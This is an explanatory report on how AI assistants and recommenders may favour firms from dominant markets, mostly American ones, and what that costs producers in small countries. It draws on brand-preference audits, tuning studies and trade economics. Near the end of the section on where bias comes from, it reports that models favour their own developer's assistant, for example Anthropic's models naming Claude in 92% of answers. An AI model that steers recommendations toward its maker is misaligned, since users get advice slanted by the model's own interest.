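# Home-market bias in AI assistants and recommenders, and its economic effect on producers in small countries

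## What is home-market bias, and which producers could it hurt?

AI systems now choose a good part of what buyers and audiences see, and many of them learned mostly from data produced in a few large countries. A runner in Sweden who asks ChatGPT, in English, which running shoes to buy will usually get about five brands, probably including Nike. When Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put 207 questions about running shoes to OpenAI's GPT-4o from a Swedish internet connection in March 2025, Nike was in the top five 85.9% of the time. If all five brands the runner sees are foreign, a small Swedish shoemaker loses a chance of a sale in its own country, and neither the shoemaker nor the runner will notice.

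ChatGPT is an AI intermediary, meaning a system that stands between producers and buyers or audiences and selects what to show. More specifically, it is an assistant, a chatbot or agent built on a large language model, which is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. An assistant answers questions, makes suggestions and sometimes buys things for the user. It can list running shoes without a catalogue, drawing on what its training text contained about them, though many assistants also use retrieval, which means searching the web or a database first and using the results in the answer.

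A recommender, by contrast, ranks items such as songs, films or products for a user, usually from records of past behaviour. The method can be very simple. According to *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021), Spotify's Global Top 50 lists the previous day's 50 most-streamed songs and is the same for everybody, while the Discover Weekly playlist differs from listener to listener. Spotify's staff choose the songs for some other lists by hand.

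AI assistants and recommenders matter to producers because they shape the consideration set, the few options a buyer compares before choosing. Position in a list also matters a lot. Aguiar and colleagues report that songs ranked higher on New Music Friday, one of Spotify's hand-picked lists, are more likely to reach a country's 200 most-streamed songs. About half of that association appears to be causal and the rest to reflect the curators' skill at spotting hits. Beyond 20th place, the effect is negligible.

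Home-market bias is showing one market's firms, media or works more than a stated baseline warrants. The favoured market is usually the one that dominates the training data or the one where the system's developer is based. "Home" means the system's home, so for the runner in Sweden, a home-market bias toward American brands favours foreign ones.

### Three leanings that are easy to confuse

An AI assistant can favor its developer's country, the user's country, or the dominant market, meaning a country that supplies a very large share of the data, sales or content in a field. The dominant market is most often the United States. The developers of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are also American, so an excess of American names in their answers could reflect a bias toward either the developer's country or the dominant market.

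DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, helps to separate bias toward the developer's country from bias in the training data. Rienecker and colleagues found that its university recommendations leaned toward American over Asian institutions almost exactly as strongly as GPT-4o's did. Bias toward the developer's country can't explain that result, but training text full of English-language writing about American universities easily could. Overall, DeepSeek's American lean was smaller than that of the two American systems. That might come from a different mix of training text or from its developer's choices, and the comparison can't show which. Whether the bias comes from the data or the developer matters because an assistant built in Stockholm on the same web text would inherit the data's lean in full.

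Favouring the user's own country is different from home-market bias and is often deliberate. Localisation adapts results to the user's country or language. Without it, the results can be odd. When the researchers sent GPT-4o weekend-getaway questions from Sweden, each in a fresh chat with no background about the user, its ten most frequent suggestions were nine American cities and Barcelona.

### Bias needs a baseline

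Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard" and insist that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may have no statistical bias when judged against driving there but does when judged against driving across the United States. Similarly, an assistant that perfectly mirrors the American shoe market is biased for a Swedish user if the standard is the Swedish market.

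Whether an assistant appears biased depends on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one country's firms hold 30% of world sales of running shoes and take 60% of the places in an assistant's answers. If the baseline is sales, the assistant shows them twice as often as it should. If the baseline is quality, and 60% of the models that independent testers rate best come from that country, the assistant shows no bias. If the baseline is what runners choose without help, and they pick that country's brands 70% of the time, the assistant shows the country's firms too little, and a critic could accuse it of bias against them.

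All of these baselines are imperfect. Sales reflect past advertising and shelf space as well as merit, quality ratings depend on who does the testing, and unaided choices reflect buyers' own habits. Researchers' choice of statistic also sets a baseline, though a less visible one. Rienecker and colleagues' main measure is the logarithm of the ratio of places going to American entities to places going to European (or Asian) ones. A score of zero means both regions get the same number of places, which would happen in few markets even if the advice were perfectly neutral.

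They recognise that a lean on this measure might reflect real dominance, so they also check the results against outside data. The models recommended mostly American shoe brands, but the ten largest shoe sellers in the ranking they cite are four American, three European and three Asian companies. This is a better test, though the ranking is by company revenue and so counts every kind of shoe. Their check on weekend trips is weaker because it uses the cities that international travellers visit most. Eight of the top ten are in Asia, so the list is of little use to someone planning a two-day trip from Stockholm.

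Aguiar and colleagues test for bias without choosing a measure of merit in advance, by comparing the later success of songs given the same rank. If one type of song goes on to attract more streams than another at the same position on a list, the curators had underrated it. The standard is the ranking that would have maximised streams. They prefer this method to controlling for every legitimate reason to rank one song above another and treating the remaining gap as bias, because some relevant factor will always be missing.

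They applied this test to 5,736 songs on New Music Friday lists in 26 countries during 2017. Songs on independent labels ranked about two places higher than their later streams warranted, and songs by women about 1.4 places higher. These results ran against complaints in the industry at the time. Independent labels suspected Spotify of favouring the major labels, some of which owned shares in it, and a journalist who monitored popular Spotify playlists had found many of them overwhelmingly male. Counting the artists suggests a bias against women, while the outcome test suggests a small bias in their favour, and both can be right.

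The same method would work for countries. If Swedish songs at rank ten regularly got more streams than American songs at rank ten, the list would be underrating Swedish music. Assistants are harder to test this way because outsiders rarely learn what users bought after reading an assistant's answer.

### Home bias in trade and the home-market effect

Economists already use two similar terms for other things. One, home bias in trade, is the tendency of buyers to favour domestic goods well beyond what size and distance would predict. The usual reference is a 1995 study by John McCallum, which found that in 1988 Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with US states of similar size and distance. A follow-up, *Do National Borders Matter for Quebec's Trade?*, found an even higher multiple for Quebec, which is mainly French-speaking.

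Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, used 1993 data to reduce McCallum's ratio to 10.7 and explained why his was so large. They estimated that the border cut trade between Canada and the United States by 44%, which is large but not extreme. But nearly all of the world's customers are across a border from a Canadian province, so the barrier also made the provinces trade with each other about six times as much as they otherwise would have. Dividing six by 0.56, the fraction of cross-border trade that remained, gives 10.7. A US state has an enormous economy on its own side of the border, and McCallum's method produces a ratio of only 1.5 when applied from the American side. Much of Canada's apparently extreme home bias therefore comes from the small size of its economy.

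The pattern persists inside the European Union's single market. *Borders within Europe* (Santamaría, Ventura and Yeşilbayraktar, 2024) uses records of about three million road shipments a year to map trade among 269 regions in 24 European countries. On average, a region's goods hold 2.2% of the market in other regions of its own country and 0.08% in foreign regions. Distance explains some of that gap, so the paper compares pairs of regions whose geography made a border between them about equally likely. It finds that a region's market share across a border is 17.5% of what it would be without one.

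"Home bias" describes a pattern in what people buy, and shoppers' preference for local brands is only one of its causes. Governments also prefer domestic suppliers, courts and regulators tend to favour national firms, roads mainly connect places within a country, and languages differ between countries.

An assistant that is unbiased against a baseline of world sales can still hurt producers who depend on domestic sales, because it ignores where the user lives. A Swedish shoemaker might have 10% of the Swedish market and 0.1% of the world market. If an assistant allocated recommendations strictly by world sales, only about one in a thousand of its recommendations to Swedish runners would go to that shoemaker.

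The home-market effect is the tendency of firms to locate in large markets "more than in proportion to market size", as described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trade and Geography* (2008), the background paper to Krugman's Nobel prize. Krugman's *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (1980) gave the effect its standard form. Making any product takes a fixed amount of labour before the first unit exists, plus a constant amount per unit, so the average cost falls as output grows and firms gain from producing in a single place. Because shipping goods abroad also costs money, the best place is near the most customers.

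In the model, the large country has (D − s) / (1 − sD) times as many firms as the small one. D is the large country's demand for a type of good divided by the small country's, and s is a number between 0 and 1 for how much buyers demand of each imported product relative to each domestic one, including what transport uses up. With twice the demand and s at 0.25, the large country has 3.5 times as many firms, which gives it 78% of the firms with two thirds of the demand. With four times the demand and the same s, the small country has no firms making that type of good.

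Krugman warned that his assumptions were extremely restrictive, but there is evidence for the general pattern. In *The More We Die, The More We Sell?*, Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues predicted each country's demand for drugs from the age and make-up of its population. They found that countries tend to be net sellers of the drugs they demand most.

The home-market effect, which would exist without AI, is a reason to interpret an assistant's answers cautiously. Where it operates, a dominant market has more than its proportionate share of producers, and a list full of American names may partly reflect that.

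### Why small-country producers are exposed twice

A small-country producer is a firm, news outlet or artist based in a country with a small domestic market, whether it sells there, abroad or both. Home bias in trade has protected its domestic sales, because buyers know the name, shops stock the product, and the language is right. An assistant trained mainly on American text can bypass these advantages, because it may give the buyer a list of options that leaves out the local producer.

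Export sales have no such protection. A foreign buyer has probably never heard of the firm, and Anderson and van Wincoop count the cost of information among the barriers that exporters face, along with design, legal and transport costs. If the foreign buyer's assistant also favours the dominant market, that barrier rises. The same bias helps an American producer both at home and abroad. Localisation would not remove the Swedish shoemaker's disadvantage, because if every assistant favoured the user's own country, the shoemaker would rank higher for about ten million people and lower for everyone else.

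Fixed costs magnify the effect of lost sales on profit. Suppose the shoemaker spends €1 million a year on design, moulds and testing, and earns €40 on each pair after materials and labour. It breaks even at 25,000 pairs, which is 2.5% of the market in a country that buys a million pairs a year, but 0.025% in a country that buys a hundred million. Suppose it sells 30,000 pairs, 18,000 of them at home, for a profit of €200,000. If it loses a tenth of its sales both at home and abroad, its profit falls by 60%, to €80,000. A rival that also earns €40 a pair, with €20 million in fixed costs and sales of two million pairs, would lose about 13% of its profit from the same percentage drop in sales.

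Losing a place in an assistant's answer doesn't always mean losing a sale, and a brand that customers ask for by name may seldom lose sales this way. Producers that do lose sales won't necessarily close. In Krugman's model, smaller countries make up for their small markets with lower wages, so part of the cost could fall on workers whose employers survive.

Home-market bias is harder on media and culture producers than on shoe producers, because nearly all the costs of media and culture are fixed. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether ten thousand people read an article or a million do. A band that sings in English can look for listeners abroad if recommenders at home don't suggest it, but a newspaper in a language that only two million people speak has almost no potential foreign readers.

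## How could an assistant or a recommender come to favour one country's firms?

An assistant can come to favour one country's firms because of the text its developer trains it on. Tuning, web search, product listings and payment schemes can then strengthen or weaken that bias, or add another. Pooling users' records across countries of very different sizes can also bias a recommender. Researchers have tested some of these steps in experiments, but the effect of the others on firms from different countries is only an inference.

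### How often the training text names a firm

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. If that text often names a brand in discussions of running shoes, the model becomes likely to name that brand when a user asks about running shoes.

Suppose two equally good shoe brands appear in a model's training text 900 times and 100 times, and the model's probabilities depend only on those counts, not on the quality of the shoes. If it samples from those probabilities, it names the brands 90% and 10% of the time, while a model that always gives its most likely answer names the first every time. Developers can choose a point in between by setting the temperature, T. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the split stays at 90 to 10. At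 T = 0.5 it becomes 0.81 to 0.01, and the second brand appears in about 1.2% of answers.

Asking an assistant for a list of brands helps a less-mentioned brand only if the list is long enough. If five brands had 900 mentions each and a sixth had 100, an assistant that always listed the five most likely names would never list the sixth.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data. A few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. Frequently mentioned countries also tend to have more land (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could often guess the larger of two countries by picking the more familiar name. A model might use the same shortcut to guess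 which of two brands is better, though this is an inference, because the paper's comparison was of land area.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two later OLMo models. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the ranking by mentions, where 1 would mean identical order. For organisations and products, the categories closest to firms, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.72.

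That supports a link between mentions and perceived popularity, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Mention counts also had a correlation of 0.755 with Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of fame, so the text mostly mentions what people already look up. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, the larger model's correlation between mentions and perceived popularity fell to 0.31. Many small-country producers probably belong in that group, and a model's judgement of which of them is better known is not much better than a guess.

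Language adds to the imbalance. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. A Swedish shoemaker whose customers review it in Swedish starts with fewer mentions than an equally well-liked American one, because there are fewer Swedish speakers to write them.

### What tuning adds

A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so developers tune it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that its own answers become more like the better ones. People used to do most of the marking, but other language models now do much of it.

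Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend one and then pick a favourite. In 26 categories, the most common pick was not the most commonly named brand. For example, it was Brooks instead of Nike, Aldi instead of Walmart and Sierra Nevada instead of Heineken. The 900-to-100 arithmetic therefore describes which brand a model names better than it describes which one a tuned assistant recommends.

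Parikh could see where the change happened because three families of open models come with a saved copy from each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked the recommended brands to advice. When asked to complete a sentence recommending a web browser, one untuned model usually continued with Firefox, although it associated "well-known" with Chrome. Supervised fine-tuning mostly left the choice unchanged. Preference optimisation then raised the share of the recommended brand over the well-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

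The preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. In 260,000 pairs used for one family, the better answer named the picked brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models that marked the answers passed on their own preferences. Some evidence supports this. GPT-4o marked the answers for another family, Tulu 3, and preference optimisation moved Tulu's picks toward the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14. If Parikh is right, a small country that tunes its own model on an American model's judgements could also import American preferences.

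Tuning changed the brand much more than the country. Of the 26 brands the models named first in those categories, 21 are American, as are 19 of the 26 they ended up picking (counting Trello and T-Mobile's US business as American). Some of the answers also make sense only for a user in the United States. The most common bank was Chase and the most common mobile carrier was Verizon, and when pressed for a favourite the models picked Ally Bank and T-Mobile instead. The questions were in English and gave no location, so it was reasonable to answer as if the user were American, but a Swede who asked the same question would also be given a bank that is no use to them.

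### A known name against unknown ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a familiar brand name matters when an assistant is given product details instead of relying on memory. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and active ingredients. A model that ignored names would have chosen the real brand about 10% of the time. The models chose it in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

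The real brand's advantage almost disappeared when the invented brand had better specifications. In those head-to-head comparisons, the models recommended the real brand only about 3% of the time. With identical specifications, the invented brand won 4% to 6% of comparisons. With the smallest improvement tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients, it won 64% to 80%. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 of a star, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews would be enough for it to win half the time.

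Those averages combine very different results from each model. With the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand over the real one 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. Even with larger advantages, Claude never chose it more than about 43% of the time, so the 0.075-star threshold does not apply to Claude.

The experiment worked the same way for USB cables and batteries. Anker, a Chinese company, was harder to displace than the American brand Duracell, which fits a bias toward familiar names better than a bias toward American ones. Chu and Hou attribute the difference to Anker's stronger presence in training data, but they didn't count mentions. Their experiment also compares a famous brand with names absent from the models' training data, so it doesn't show where a real Swedish shoemaker would fall between the two.

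A persuasive description can win recommendations for an unknown brand even when its product is no better. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical but added an invented clinical trial to the unknown brand's description, that brand beat the real one in 73% of comparisons. In the ten-product lists, one invented brand with such a claim cut the real brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made the claim, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. Invented brands that made no claim while a rival did got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. A small producer could therefore gain by writing a more persuasive, ideally truthful description, but the gain shrinks as competitors do the same.

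These results are most encouraging for small producers when the assistant sees the product specifications, which it often may not. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the option of searching the web, the model answered the recommendation questions in all 42 categories without searching once. If an assistant doesn't look up a lesser-known product, that product's better specifications can't outweigh a competitor's famous name.

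### The search index and the language of the query

When an assistant does search, its answer depends on which pages the search engine has indexed, how it ranks them and the query, which the assistant writes itself and not always in the user's language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports that models still made many language errors in their requests to software tools after being explicitly told to keep the user's language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that must answer in German but whose model reasons in English by default. To make it reason in another language, the researchers had to both instruct it to and write the opening sentence of its reasoning.

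A Swedish runner's question could therefore become an English query, which would return mostly English-language reviews of brands sold in English-speaking countries. The language errors have been measured, but the rest is an inference, because neither experiment checked the nationality of the brands in the answer.

Search can also weaken a famous brand's advantage. Chu and Hou built a simple retrieval step that ranked the ten skincare products by how closely their descriptions matched the request. The real brand ranked 8.5th on average. When the step passed only the top five to the model, the real brand was never among them, so its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero. The share returned to 100% when the step passed on all ten. Commercial search is more elaborate and may favour well-known sites, so the effect in ChatGPT or Gemini may be different.

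### Which countries' merchants can take part

Merchants can also send information to an assistant directly. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* invites retailers to upload product feeds, files listing their goods with prices and availability, which ChatGPT may use in its answers. This route is fairly open, since firms in every country where OpenAI supports ChatGPT can claim a profile through its Business Hub, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising was available in 89 countries in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

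Tools that let an assistant deal with customers or handle payments reach far fewer countries. Business Agents, which answer shoppers' questions for a firm, began with eligible American firms, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent pay for a purchase the user has approved, started in November 2026 with Pro subscribers in the United States. The Wallet limits buyers by country, but shops can accept its payments with their existing systems if their websites don't block agents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

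Google has gone further abroad, but mainly to large or English-speaking markets. Its direct checkout lets shoppers buy inside AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. It launched in Canada in early November (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*) and in Australia and India on December 1 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*). Google's Universal Cart, a shopping cart that works across Search and the Gemini app, was available only in the United States when it launched in October. Google plans to bring it to Canada, Australia and the UK next, but its list does not include the EU (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). Google's hub for merchants who want to set up these checkouts is open only to selected American merchants, and Canadian and Australian merchants must wait until 2027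 (Rijo, 2026, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*).

These limits mostly affect the Swedish shoemaker's exports. A runner in Stockholm can't yet buy through any of these checkouts, so the checkouts give American brands no extra advantage there. In the United States, an American rival may be able to sell inside the conversation, while the Swedish firm has to send the buyer to its own website.

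It is less clear whether that affects recommendations. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched an earlier scheme, Instant Checkout, it disclosed that ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product partly by whether they had enabled it. That rule affected which shop got the sale, so it might have made little difference to a brand sold by many shops. OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Any claim that today's schemes raise a merchant's ranking would be an inference.

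Being left out may not have cost much so far. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout and found that shoppers completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate they did after clicking through to its own site (Albu, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, 2026). Shops can also reach AI buyers without joining a particular assistant's scheme. Shopify, which runs online stores for other firms, now lets agents that operate a web browser check out at all its eligible merchants (PYMNTS, *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents*, 2026).

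### Pooled user data in recommenders

When a recommender pools plays from every country, the count favours large countries. Suppose a music service has 100 million American users and 2 million Swedish ones. A Swedish band reaches 30% of the Swedes and no Americans, or 600,000 listeners. An American band reaches 10% of the users in each country, or 10.2 million listeners. Swedes are three times as likely to play the Swedish band as the American one, but the pooled count puts the American band ahead by 17 to 1.

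A personalised recommender avoids part of the problem by comparing each listener with others who have similar habits. This works for a Swede who has played a dozen Swedish songs, because the system can suggest what similar Swedes like, but one who has just joined or has played only international hits will look much like an American. If that listener plays the American songs the system suggests, those plays become part of the data it learns from next. Researchers have simulated this feedback loop for music.

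Research on recommenders has long documented that popular items get disproportionate exposure, according to *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026). In this example, it is an inference that items from large countries benefit as a result, and the size of the effect depends on the service. A service that gives enough weight to the listener's country could remove the effect entirely.

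### Does the lean come from the developer or from the data?

Models built in different countries should favour different countries if developers caused the lean, and the same country if the data caused it. Haslett and colleagues gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans. On World Values Survey questions about whether things such as divorce and corporal punishment are justifiable, the models' similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 narrower for Chinese-made models than for American-made ones. On the other survey, the developer's country made no detectable difference. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found that DeepSeek's models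 were closer to American culture than to Chinese culture.

Chinese developers may have trained their models on mostly English text, or on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. Haslett and colleagues also suspect that the common practice of tuning models to avoid harm plays a part, because the American respondents put much more weight on avoiding harm than the Chinese ones did. They can't tell which of these explanations is right because the companies keep their training data secret.

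The developer's influence is easier to see in answers about politics. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, the French model Mistral and xAI's Grok rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher still in Chinese. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the foreign models did. The researchers attribute part of DeepSeek's treatment of Xi to its guardrails, the rules a developer imposes on answers, because its written reasoning mentioned topics it had to avoid. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), which covers disputes between the United States and China, the developer's country and the language of the question each explained about 12% of the variation in answers. These political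 biases may not extend to product recommendations, since a government has less reason to care which running shoes a model recommends than how it describes the president.

These surveys measure opinions rather than purchases, so a model could share American views on divorce and still recommend Swedish shoes. There is less evidence on recommendations, but much of it also suggests that the bias comes from the data. For example, DeepSeek preferred American universities, although its American lean was smaller overall. Parikh found that models from every major lab moved away from the best-known brands toward the same alternatives, which would be unlikely if each lab were promoting its own country's firms. The labs' models did favour their own AI assistants. When asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, against 15% for other labs' models. This favouritism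 did not extend to other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other labs' models did.

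## Do assistants recommend firms and places from dominant markets more than their standing warrants?

The running-shoe questions discussed earlier come from ChoiceEval, a test that Rienecker and colleagues built to measure whether assistants favour particular brands and countries. In March 2025, working from Sweden, they put 2,070 English questions to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All three favoured American options on most topics, but the strength of this preference varied a great deal, and part of it may come from how the researchers asked the questions.

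### How ChoiceEval counts

Six of the ten topics are products or services (hotel chains, running shoes, electric cars, laptops, smartphones and telecoms providers) and four are cultural (travel destinations, universities, weekend getaway cities and wine regions). For each topic, the researchers described nine kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or people who care most about performance. GPT-4o then wrote 23 questions for each kind of user, or 207 per topic, and the researchers checked them by hand.

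One sample question asks which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights. GPT-4o listed three US airlines (Delta, Alaska and Hawaiian), two Asian ones (Japan Airlines and ANA) and no European ones. To turn such an answer into data, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the recommendations five separate times and kept the five names that came up most often. A person then merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

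For each kind of user, the researchers added up each region's places, added 0.5 to each total, divided one by the other and took the natural logarithm. If American firms got 140 places and European firms got 10, the score is ln(140.5/10.5), or about 2.6, which corresponds to a ratio of about 13 to 1. Adding 0.5 avoids division by zero when a region gets no places. The published score for a topic is the average over the nine kinds of user.

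The added 0.5 makes the largest ratios unreliable. With 71 American places and no European ones, the score is ln(71.5/0.5), or 4.96, which is a ratio of 143 to 1. Adding 1 instead would have given 72 to 1. A very high ratio therefore shows only that the other region almost never appeared.

### Where the lean is strong and where it disappears

The table converts the average scores into ratios. A ratio of 5 means five American places for every European or Asian one, and a ratio below 1 means the other region got more places.

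| Topic | US per European place: GPT-4o | Gemini | DeepSeek | US per Asian place: GPT-4o | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 11 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Laptops | 143 | 80 | 56 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 | 12 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Telecoms providers | 3.8 | 21 | 4.8 | 140 | 36 | 23 |
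| Universities | 8.6 | 12 | 13 | 143 | 42 | 140 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 5.5 | 47 | 0.4 | 15 | 47 | 1.4 |

All three assistants leaned strongly towards American universities and clearly, though less strongly, towards American hotel chains. On smartphones, Gemini and DeepSeek gave American and Asian brands about equal space, while GPT-4o gave Asian brands about 1.4 places for every American one. Most of the world's phones are Asian brands, so even an equal split could favour American brands relative to their sales. For weekend trips, DeepSeek suggested 2.7 European cities for every American one. It named Paris in 51.2% of its answers, while Gemini's most common suggestion was Asheville, North Carolina.

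The remaining two topics, travel and wine, concern whole countries, so the researchers only checked how often the United States appeared. It was the most common travel destination for all three assistants, in 32% to 49% of answers. GPT-4o also named it in 86.1% of its wine answers, more often than France, Italy, Spain or any other country. Gemini and DeepSeek named France most often for wine.

In Rienecker and colleagues' results, the two American assistants, GPT-4o and Gemini, lean American on most topics, but "about 7 to 1" is a poor summary of the lean. Of their 32 comparisons, 17 exceed 7 to 1 and nine are below 4 to 1, including Gemini's 2.4 to 1 for electric cars against Europe. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the ratios for the two assistants approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison.

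The results are much less informative about small countries than about the United States, because the researchers dropped every name that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers before counting. A Swedish shoemaker that an assistant named in 4% of answers would count as never named. The cut-off also removes little-known American names, and it isn't clear whether it raises or lowers the ratios.

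The researchers then sorted the remaining names by region of headquarters and found four Canadian names, three Australasian ones and none from Africa or South America. Each European or Asian country came up at most a few times, too few to compare countries. The "Europe" category in the table could therefore consist of little more than large German brands such as Adidas and BMW. Firms from poorer countries may also fare badly when an assistant considers them. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave consistently negative assessments of companies from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia) on financial, humanitarian and legal tasks.

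### Do sales and rankings justify the lean?

A ratio above 1 is only a bias if American firms deserve fewer places than they got. The researchers compared some of their results with outside data, and the best evidence is for universities. The top ten of the 2025 QS World University Rankings has five European universities, four American and one Asian. All three assistants filled most of their top tens with American universities and gave them at least 8.6 places for every European one. QS is only one ranking, and the best university in the world is a poor suggestion for a student with average grades. Still, it's hard to think of a reasonable standard that would justify giving American universities more than eight times as many places as European ones.

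Rienecker and colleagues check electric cars less thoroughly. They point out that China's BYD sells more electric vehicles than any other maker and that Toyota and Hyundai are major global manufacturers, but they don't compare market shares with shares of places. For hotels, they only observe that Shangri-La and Mandarin Oriental, two Asian luxury groups, are internationally recognised. A comparison using rooms or revenue might show that Marriott's size justifies its position as the most common answer from all three assistants. They report no check for laptops, where the huge ratio against Europe is probably because Europe has hardly any large laptop makers.

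The running-shoe check described earlier is stronger than these but weaker than the one for universities.

### Is an American answer reasonable for an English question?

Like Parikh's questions, ChoiceEval's were in English and gave no location, so answers that suit an American, such as Verizon for a phone contract or Asheville for a weekend trip, may have been reasonable guesses. Rarely recommending BYD would also make sense, because American consumers couldn't buy its cars at the time. If so, ChoiceEval partly measures where assistants assume their users live, and is weaker evidence of how they rate firms.

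This objection is strongest for telecoms and weekend trips, where a good answer depends on the user's location. It is weaker for universities, which admit students from abroad, and for laptops and running shoes, which sell under the same names in many countries. Even when it is reasonable for an assistant to assume that a Swedish user is American, producers in a small country like Sweden still miss the recommendation.

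An assistant may also have information that the question doesn't contain, such as the user's location. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, tested this in August 2026 by asking ChatGPT, without logging in, for accounting software for freelancers. Twelve requests in English from connections in Istanbul and Tallinn produced no Turkish or Estonian supplier, while FreshBooks and QuickBooks appeared in all 12 answers. In two of the six Tallinn answers, ChatGPT mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that tax and invoicing rules favoured a local product, but then listed five foreign ones, so a wrong guess about location can't explain those two answers.

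Other results in the same study support the objection. Żatuchin also sent questions through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the model and carries no information about the user's location. English questions got American answers through the API, while ChatGPT itself sometimes named local suppliers in Oslo and Berlin. When Żatuchin asked in the country's own language, local suppliers appeared in nearly every answer. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), which covers twelve European languages, also found that English-only tests understate how often assistants recommend local brands. Switching from English to the brand's home language raised a local brand's share of recommendations by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a global brand's by 0.15. ChoiceEval's ratios for Sweden might therefore have been much smaller if its questions had been in Swedish.

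Language mattered only for some products. Żatuchin also asked for project management software, and no domestic supplier appeared in any city or language, although Germany has several. ClickUp, Asana and Teamwork appeared in every answer in Berlin, Oslo and Istanbul. Żatuchin suggests that accounting is different because each country has its own tax rules.

Many of the firms favored in these English answers are not American, so a count of American names would miss them. FreshBooks and Wave, another accounting product that ChatGPT often named, are Canadian. Xero, which appeared in all six English answers in Istanbul, is from New Zealand, and Teamwork is Irish. The answers seem to favor firms that sell to English-speaking customers, which can include firms from small countries.

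The samples are small, with six runs of each question and only two products tested across languages. Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, which measures how visible brands are in AI answers and so has an interest in the subject.

### What newer models recommend

Newer models have replaced all three that ChoiceEval tested, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun. The closest substitute is Parikh's test from autumn 2026, in which six categories match ChoiceEval's product topics. When asked to recommend one brand in each, the 2026 models most often named Tesla, Marriott, Brooks, Lenovo, Samsung and T-Mobile. Each had been the top choice of at least one of the three assistants ChoiceEval tested in 2025.

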